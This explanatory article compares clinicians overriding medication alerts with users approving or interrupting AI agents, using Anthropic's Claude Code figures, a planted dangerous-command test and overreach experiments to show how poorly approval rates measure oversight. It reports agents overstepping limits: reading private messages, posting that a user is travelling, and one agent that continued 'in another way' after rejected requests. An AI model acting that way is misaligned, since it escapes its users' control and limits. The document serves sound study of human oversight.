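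In a primary care trial of an AI clinical support tool, treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the group with the tool and 2.0% in the other group, according to ReachMD, a medical news outlet. The University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* reports that the tool was safe and improved clinical decisions but did not significantly change short-term outcomes.

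The trial does not rule out an effect on patients. With two groups of about equal size, and allowing only for chance, the results would be consistent with anything from 20% fewer failures with the tool to 40% more. Assigning clinicians instead of patients widens that range. Epocrates, a clinical reference service, reports that detecting a modest benefit in such a setting would require more than 100,000 patients. The control group may also have included clinicians who used the tool in the earlier rollout, which ended four days before the trial began. Clinicians in that rollout had learned to avoid triggering many red alerts, and they may have kept those better habits during the trial.

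### Filters that learn from past alerts

Machine learning can also filter alerts from ordinary rules. The software uses past records to estimate how likely each alert is to be useful and hides those that score low. Its estimates depend on how developers label past alerts as useful or not. Developers may be tempted to base the labels on whether clinicians overrode the alerts, because every hospital has thousands of override records and nobody has to review a chart.

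But a filter trained on overrides cannot distinguish those caused by irrelevant alerts from those caused by inattention. Suppose a hospital has 900 alerts about one pair of drugs, none of them relevant, and 100 about another pair, 40 of them relevant. Inattentive clinicians override 98% of the first group and 97% of the second. A filter that hides any alert more than 95% likely to be overridden will hide all 1,000, including the 40 relevant ones. Its predictions will still match 97.9% of the clinicians' responses.

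Attentive clinicians would have heeded most of the 40, and the filter would have kept showing that warning. Training a filter on past overrides is therefore more dangerous the less clinicians read their alerts. In the Alabama hospital that Masud and colleagues studied, such a filter would hide nearly every allergy alert, because prescribers overrode almost all of them, even those about potentially life-threatening reactions. Once a filter wrongly hides an alert, clinicians can no longer respond to it, so new data can never correct the mistake. Instead of using overrides, Masud and colleagues look in the record for evidence that the patient has tolerated the drug, which does not depend on how anyone responded to the alert.

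A filter could use clinical results instead of overrides to determine which alerts are needed. Chazard, Boudry and colleagues (2021), in *Towards The Automated, Empirical Filtering of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts*, studied past patients taking vitamin K antagonists, the class of drugs that includes warfarin. These drugs are suitable because the INR shows whether an interaction has affected the patient. But clinical results are biased too, because if doctors usually heed a warning and lower the warfarin dose, few patients will have a high INR, and the filter may classify the warning as unnecessary.

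Having reviewers judge whether each alert was relevant avoids both problems, but it is expensive and the results depend on the criteria. A hospital could train a filter on a sample of these judgments, then run it silently before letting it hide any alerts. Khan and Schnipper report that Brigham and Women's Hospital already tests new alerts silently for up to a month. Once the filter is in use, the hospital should keep showing a small random share of the alerts it would hide, so it can still detect mistakes.

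### Measures to report together

A hospital that changes its alerts needs several measures, because a change can improve one and worsen another:

| Measure | How to obtain it | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Alert volume | Alerts per 100 orders, and the time clinicians spend on them | A better override rate with no lighter burden |
| Response to relevant alerts | Chart review of heeded and overridden alerts | Changes made mainly in response to irrelevant alerts |
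| Missed harms | Removed rules running silently, with chart review | Dangerous orders that no longer trigger a warning |
| Delays | Time from the first attempt to order a drug to the first dose | Necessary treatment held up by a hard stop |
| Patient outcomes | Comparison of randomized or staggered groups | Better prescribing without healthier patients |

Khan and Schnipper cite a health system where 53,106 interruptive alerts a month took up about 71 hours of clinicians' time, or just under five seconds per alert. This average makes it easy to convert a reduction in alerts into hours saved.

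Missed harms are the outcome most likely to go unmeasured, because a hospital has no record of hidden alerts unless it keeps the rules running in the background. Knight and colleagues cite a study of drugs that lengthen the QT interval, in which limiting alerts to the drugs well known for this effect would have identified fewer than half of the patients at risk of a dangerous heart rhythm. The remaining alerts would have been no more accurate than before.

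Even when clinicians follow an alert, patients can be worse off. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, a 2025 review of 69 studies, found that almost all reported better prescribing. But in one of them, surgical infections rose after a hospital introduced an alert meant to shorten preventive antibiotic courses in heart surgery.

An override rate can fall while safety worsens. For example, a hospital's software might flag all 300 orders a month that a doctor should change, along with 9,700 that are fine. The hospital then switches off the 8,000 alerts that doctors override most often.

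| Per month | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts shown | 10,000 | 2,000 |
| Relevant alerts shown | 300 | 150 |
| Relevant alerts heeded | 200 | 120 |
| Irrelevant alerts heeded | 300 | 180 |
| Override rate | 95% | 85% |
| Dangerous orders left unchanged | 100 | 180 |

The doctors here do become more attentive. They heed 80% of the relevant alerts they see, up from 67%, and the override rate falls by ten percentage points. But 150 dangerous orders no longer trigger an alert, so 80 more go ahead each month.

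To find those orders, the hospital would have to keep the old rules running silently and review some of the 8,000 alerts it no longer shows. Fewer than 2% of them are relevant, so a random sample of 400 would contain only seven or eight. Reviewers would find more relevant alerts by starting with the combinations most likely to cause serious harm, then adding a smaller random sample of the rest.

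## Reading approval and interruption rates for AI agents

Decision-support software warns doctors about actions they propose, such as prescribing co-trimoxazole for a patient on warfarin. With an AI agent, which uses a language model to carry out tasks with some independence, the software proposes the action, such as deleting a file or sending an email, and the person may object. Many agents show a permission prompt, a request for approval before they take an action. People can also interrupt an agent while it is working.

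Approving a permission prompt is like overriding an alert, because in both cases the person lets the planned action go ahead unchanged. Rejecting a prompt or interrupting the agent is like heeding an alert.

| Medication alerts | AI agents |
|---|---|
| A clinician enters an order | An agent proposes an action |
| An alert appears | A permission prompt appears |
| The alert is relevant | The person should stop or change the action |
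| The clinician overrides the alert | The person approves the action |
| The clinician heeds the alert | The person rejects the action or interrupts the agent |

The formula for the override rate therefore also gives the approval rate. Here *p* is the share of prompts about actions that the person should stop, *h* is the share of those prompts that the person rejects, and *f* is the share of all other prompts that the person rejects.

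A decision-support alert appears because a rule has found a possible problem, whereas a permission prompt usually appears because the agent is about to take a certain type of action, such as running a command. A person who approves the prompt is not going against any advice. Most prompts may well concern harmless actions, so a high approval rate is even less surprising than a high override rate.

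### Approving commands and rejecting plans

Users of Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, approve 97% of its permission prompts but reject 39% of its plans, according to the company's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026). In a permission prompt, the agent typically asks to run one command on the user's computer, while a plan describes how it intends to carry out a whole task.

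Anthropic thinks that many users approve prompts reflexively, though it adds that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands. The high rejection rate for plans suggests that users are willing to object. But it doesn't show that they read prompts less carefully than plans, because users could reject plans more often for several other reasons.

A user who rejects a plan may only be refining it. *Choose a permission mode*, a copy of Claude Code's documentation from April 2026, lists three ways to approve a plan and a fourth option, "keep planning", which sends the user's feedback to the agent for another round. A user who likes the plan but wants an extra test would have to choose "keep planning" or approve the plan without the test. If Anthropic counts every such choice as a rejection, the 39% includes many small revisions. Changing a dose counts as heeding an alert, so counting a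 revised plan as an objection is reasonable, but most revisions probably have nothing to do with danger.

A plan also contains more to object to than a command does. If users object to 3% of individual steps, and the objections are independent, they will object to at least one step in 39% of 16-step plans. The same level of attention could therefore produce both of Anthropic's figures.

Reviewing a plan also makes later objections less likely, because a user who has corrected the plan should already have accepted, in outline, most of the commands that follow. People who ask for a plan may also be more cautious, or have harder tasks, than people who let the agent start immediately. A fairer comparison would use the same people and tasks, and compare single commands with one-step plans.

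### A planted test with 1,053 testers

Anthropic also ran a test with 1,053 paid testers, recruited through a research vendor, who knew only that they were taking part in a coding study. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving the prompt did not run the command.

143 testers (13.6%) caught the dangerous command, with a margin of error from chance alone of about two percentage points. Testers caught about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

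The test estimates *h*, the share of dangerous commands that users catch. An approval rate cannot, because it barely changes with *h* when dangerous commands are rare. Suppose one prompt in 1,000 is for a dangerous command and users reject 3% of the others. The approval rate is 97.0% if they catch 13.6% of the dangerous commands and 96.9% if they catch 90%.

The 5% figure is also close to the 3% of prompts that users reject in ordinary use. If the testers rejected routine prompts at about that rate, those far into a session hardly distinguished dangerous commands from harmless ones. They would resemble the Alabama prescribers, who overrode allergy alerts almost equally often whether or not the recorded reaction was life-threatening. Readers could check this if Anthropic reported how often its testers rejected routine prompts.

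The fall from 17% to 5% may partly reflect differences between testers rather than fatigue. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two figures describe different people. Someone who approves everything quickly reaches 50 prompts sooner than someone who reads each one, so the later group may have contained more careless testers from the start. Anthropic could have avoided most of this problem by randomizing how many prompts each tester saw before the dangerous one, but it does not say that it did. It also does not report how many testers were in each group. If only 100 had seen 50 or more prompts, an observed rate of 5% would be compatible with a true rate from about 2% to 11%.

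The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had little to lose by approving a destructive command. People may be more careful with their own files. But the testers also knew that someone was evaluating them, which could have made them more careful than usual. It is hard to say which effect was larger.

Their expertise is also unclear. They are "paid professional testers" in Anthropic's text but "paid developers" in the chart caption that Willison (2026) reproduces on his blog. An experienced developer who approved a dangerous command probably did not read it, but a software tester who rarely uses a command line might have read it carefully without recognising the danger.

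Anthropic published the result while promoting an automated check that would replace most permission prompts, so a low score for human reviewers supported its case. That is a reason for an independent team to repeat the test, preferably with developers working on copies of their own projects. Still, 13.6% is so low that these limitations would have to matter a great deal before we could conclude that people usually catch dangerous commands.

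### Interruptions as users gain experience

People who approve fewer prompts may supervise an agent in other ways. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) found that Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, this share had risen to over 40%.

The interruption rate is the share of turns in which a user stops the agent while it is working. A turn lasts from when the agent starts work until it finishes, asks a question or is stopped. The interruption rate also rose with experience, from 5% among users with around 10 sessions to about 9% among more experienced users.

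Anthropic interprets this to mean that new users check each action before it happens, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. This is plausible, but a higher interruption rate does not show that users catch more mistakes, because without approval prompts, interrupting is the only way to stop the agent during a turn.

Suppose a user gives an agent 100 tasks, each taking one turn, and it goes wrong in 10 of them:

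| | With permission prompts | With full auto-approval |
|---|---|---|
| Mistakes stopped at a prompt | 6 | 0 |
| Mistakes stopped by an interruption | 3 | 7 |
| Mistakes not stopped during the turn | 1 | 3 |
| Interruption rate | 3% | 7% |

The interruption rate more than doubles even though the user stops fewer mistakes. An analyst comparing the two ways of working should count each turn once if the user rejected a prompt, interrupted the agent, or did both.

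Auto-approval alone probably does not explain the whole increase Anthropic found. If experience changed nothing else, and both kinds of session had the same number of turns, users would have to interrupt 1% of turns in sessions with prompts and 21% in sessions without them. Such a large gap seems unlikely. Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may also give the agent harder tasks, which need more human input. Longer turns could also raise the share of turns interrupted, even if people interrupt at the same rate per minute.

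The study included only people who had signed up after September 19, 2025, so its most experienced users, who had reached 750 sessions by publication, had averaged about five a day. These unusually heavy users may have interrupted the agent more often than others from the beginning. Following each person from their first session would help separate the effect of experience from differences between people.

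The choice of denominator can even reverse the trend in how often people intervene. Among Anthropic's own staff, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. This doesn't contradict the rise among customers, since the groups and measures differ.

### When an interruption means something else

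People interrupt agents for reasons other than mistakes. Anthropic used its own model to sort 500,000 interruptions by reason:

| Reason for interrupting | Share |
|---|---|
| To provide missing technical context or corrections | 32% |
| The agent was slow, hanging or excessive | 17% |
| The user had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| The user wanted to take the next step | 7% |
| To change the requirements | 5% |

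Only the first group clearly includes corrections, and some users in that group were adding information they had left out. Using a model to sort the cases avoids the careless choices people make when picking from a list of override reasons, but the model can only infer what the user was thinking.

People interrupt agents that use websites for similarly varied reasons. *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (2026) found that people stepped in to correct wrong actions, break repetitive loops, and express preferences they had not thought to mention. Someone who asked for toothpaste might name a brand only after seeing the agent choose another. Others took over before anything had gone wrong, to prevent a mistake they could not undo. An interruption can therefore follow a good action, just as a doctor can change an order after an irrelevant alert.

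Users also make many of their objections after the agent has finished. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 coding sessions from open-source developers who had agreed to publish their logs. Users of Claude Code interrupted 4.5% of turns, but after about 46% of prompts they corrected the agent's work, rejected it or reported that it had failed. Interruptions and these later objections together followed 50.2% of prompts. Counting only interruptions would therefore make these users seem to object rarely, when they objected about half the time.

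A language model classified the pushback, and developers who publish their logs may not behave like other users. The study also found that 65% of the agent's code survived in sessions where the agent wrote practically all the code that developers saved to their projects, compared with 56% in sessions where people and the agent both contributed. Baumann and colleagues note that the higher rate could mean that the code was better or that people checked it less.

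Security results slightly support the second explanation. Sessions in which the agent wrote nearly everything introduced 0.47 detected vulnerabilities per 1,000 lines of code, compared with 0.15 in the shared sessions. The projects may have differed in other ways, and automatic scanners miss some problems and report false ones. Still, users kept more of the agent's code where the scanner found more problems, so a high survival rate is weak evidence of good code.

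### Actions that go beyond the task

Most approval rates don't show how many of the proposed actions people should have stopped. Yan (2026) avoided this problem in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* by writing the agent's actions in advance. In the August 2026 experiment, 113 people who did not work in software supervised an agent through a simulated day of emails, travel and purchases. Of the agent's 18 actions, 11 were necessary for the assigned tasks and 7 were overreaching, meaning they went beyond those tasks. For example, the agent tried to read private messages and post publicly that the user was travelling.

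One group of 34 people had to approve or reject every action, giving values for all three unknowns in the formula. About 39% of the prompts concerned overreach (*p*). Participants approved 96 of the 238 overreaching actions (40.3%) and rejected about 60% (*h*). They approved 94% of the necessary actions and rejected 6% (*f*). Their overall approval rate was 73%.

If the same people had been equally attentive but only 1% of the actions had been overreaching, their approval rate would have been about 94%. People can therefore approve more than 90% of actions and still catch most of the ones they should stop. They would probably catch fewer if overreach were that rare, because they would have less reason to expect it. The testers in Anthropic's experiment, who saw one dangerous command among many ordinary prompts, caught far fewer.

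The approval rate for overreaching actions depends strongly on which actions are given that label. Participants approved a call to the airport to confirm a flight 88% of the time, but approved each of the other six overreaching actions between 21% and 35% of the time. Excluding the call lowers the overall rate from 40% to 32%. Many people would welcome such a call from an assistant even if they had not asked for it, so approving it was not necessarily a mistake.

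Yan also tested whether people would do better if they set rules in advance. A second group of 35 chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action, such as spending money and deleting things. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules and then approved 66.8% of the overreaching actions that appeared in prompts. Actions set to "never" did not produce prompts, which could have raised this percentage because the remaining actions were ones people found more acceptable.

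The comparison is fairer when it counts the actions that finally went ahead. The group with rules let 148 of 245 overreaching actions go ahead (60%), compared with 40% in the group that had to decide on every action. The group with rules saw an average of 10.9 prompts instead of 18, but seeing fewer prompts did not make them more protective. This resembles the result from Baltimore, where clinicians did not heed more of the other alerts after many interaction alerts were switched off. A third group, for whom a model approved eight routine actions automatically, approved 46.1% of overreaching actions.

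Before the simulated day, participants said how they would want an agent to handle some of the same actions, so their approvals can also be judged against their own preferences. In the group with rules, prompts appeared for 56 overreaching actions that participants had said the agent should never take, and they approved 24. Some may have changed their minds when they saw the details, but these approvals are better evidence of inattention than the approval of a useful phone call would be.

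The experiment took about 11 minutes and put nobody's money or messages at risk. It shows how approval rates depend on the actions and the interface, but its 40.3% figure is a poor estimate of how often people approve overreach in daily life.

### What practitioners say about prompts

For *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 others. Of the 107 survey respondents who answered questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed them, and 20.6% said they approved by default. A third (33.6%) said they had become less careful over time.

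These answers describe what people believe or want to admit, not how many prompts they read. Many respondents also came through professional contacts and online communities. In the interviews, one practitioner said that after seeing many similar requests, "I stopped caring", and another described skipping all reading when a deadline was three hours away.

About 77% of respondents said they checked requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges more carefully, and 64% said the same of unexpected requests. An agent's developer could test whether they do by comparing approval rates for these requests with approval rates for requests to read a file, just as a hospital can compare override rates for alerts that differ in risk.

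Practitioners also approve requests because they are tired or in a hurry, so Salerno and colleagues warn against treating repeated approvals as a stable preference. An agent that used past approvals to learn which prompts to skip would have the same weakness as a filter that uses overrides to learn which alerts to hide.

Rejections are ambiguous too. One interviewee refused several requests from an agent that was fixing a program. The agent then stopped asking and continued in another way, and he could not tell whether it had respected the limits he meant to set. Similarly, doctors in the Seoul emergency department dropped an order after an alert and then entered it again. To know whether a rejection worked, an analyst has to check whether the agent later achieved the same result by another route.

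### Where the comparison weakens

Many of an agent's actions are easier to reverse than a dose of medicine. Programmers can usually restore earlier versions of their files, so it may be sensible for them to approve a change without reading it and inspect it afterwards. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 74% said they manually reviewed the agent's changes. A log of approvals would not record this review, much as an order log does not record the blood test that a doctor arranges after overriding an alert.

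Reviewing an action later does not help if the agent has already sent an email or deleted the only copy of a database. Anthropic estimated that 0.8% of agent actions through its public API were irreversible. Its model made this estimate from each action's context, and the sample covered many products besides Claude Code. Even if the estimate is right, a small share of a very large number of actions can include many serious ones, so approval rates for irreversible actions deserve separate reporting.

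The stakes also vary more for permission prompts than for medication alerts. A medication alert always concerns a patient, whereas a permission prompt may concern a spelling correction or a company's customer records. An average approval rate mostly reflects whichever kind of prompt is more common. If someone rightly approves a thousand spelling corrections and wrongly approves one deletion of customer records, almost all of their decisions are correct, but the one mistake does serious harm.

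Clinicians and agent users also differ in expertise. A doctor has training in the drugs they prescribe, and a pharmacist often checks the order, but an agent may ask a person to approve a command they cannot read. This person would need a plain description of what the command does and whether they can undo it. Reading the prompt more slowly or seeing fewer prompts would not help. In the formula, a lack of understanding lowers *h* in the same way as inattention, so a planted test should ask people afterwards what they thought the command would do.

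Reviewers also lack settled criteria for judging whether an approval was right. Chart reviewers disagree about how soon a patient on warfarin needs a blood test, but they agree that bleeding is the harm to prevent. Reviewers of an agent's actions could ask whether an action was dangerous, whether it was part of the task, or whether the user would have wanted it. If an agent deletes some unused temporary files while fixing a program, the action may be harmless and welcome but outside the task. Anthropic's test asked whether actions were dangerous and Yan's asked whether they were part of the task, which is another reason not to compare their results directly.

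### Questions to ask about a published rate

A reader can ask the same questions about any approval or interruption rate. The table applies them to Anthropic's figure that users approve 97% of permission prompts.

| Question | Answer for the 97% figure |
|---|---|
| What does the rate count? | Permission prompts, not people or sessions, so heavy users may dominate it. Anthropic gives no total and no dates. |
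| Which actions never produced a prompt? | Many. A quarter of interactive sessions start with prompts switched off, and about half of the users who work from the command line have written rules that approve some commands automatically. |
| What counts as a rejection? | Anthropic does not define it. A user might reject a command as dangerous, or simply want the agent to try something else. |
| What happened next? | Unknown. Users may have undone approved actions, and the agent may have found a way around rejected ones. |
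| How many actions should people have stopped? | Unknown, because nobody reviewed a sample of the prompts. |
| Does the rate change with risk? | Anthropic reports one rate for all prompts, so readers cannot compare deletions with harmless commands. |
| Has anyone measured how often people catch danger? | Yes, but in paid testers working on unfamiliar projects, who caught 13.6% of dangerous commands. |
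| Who published the rate, and why? | The agent's developer, while arguing for an automated replacement for the prompts. |

The missing prompts matter most when estimating how much control people have. If sessions with prompts switched off contain as many actions as other sessions, 25 of every 100 actions that could have produced a prompt go ahead without one. Users reject 3% of the other 75, so they stop about 2 of the 100. Automatic approval rules would lower this number further. They also change which commands appear in the remaining prompts, probably by removing the most familiar ones.

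Rejections will also become harder to count correctly. According to Anthropic's *permission modes*, newer versions of Claude Code, when started by another program, automatically deny some actions that need approval. Counting these denials as human decisions would overstate how careful people were. Salerno and colleagues cite an earlier approval rate of 93% for Claude Code, so the share of rejected prompts appears to have fallen from 7% to 3%. Users may have become less attentive, but a better agent, a new mix of users or a different way of counting could also explain the drop.

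How worrying the 97% approval rate is depends on how many actions users should have stopped. Users rejected 3% of prompts, so they could have caught every dangerous action if 1% of the proposed actions were dangerous, but at most 30% of them if 10% were. Anthropic could better estimate the share they caught by having independent reviewers judge a random sample of approved and rejected prompts, plus extra cases of the types of action that are hardest to undo.
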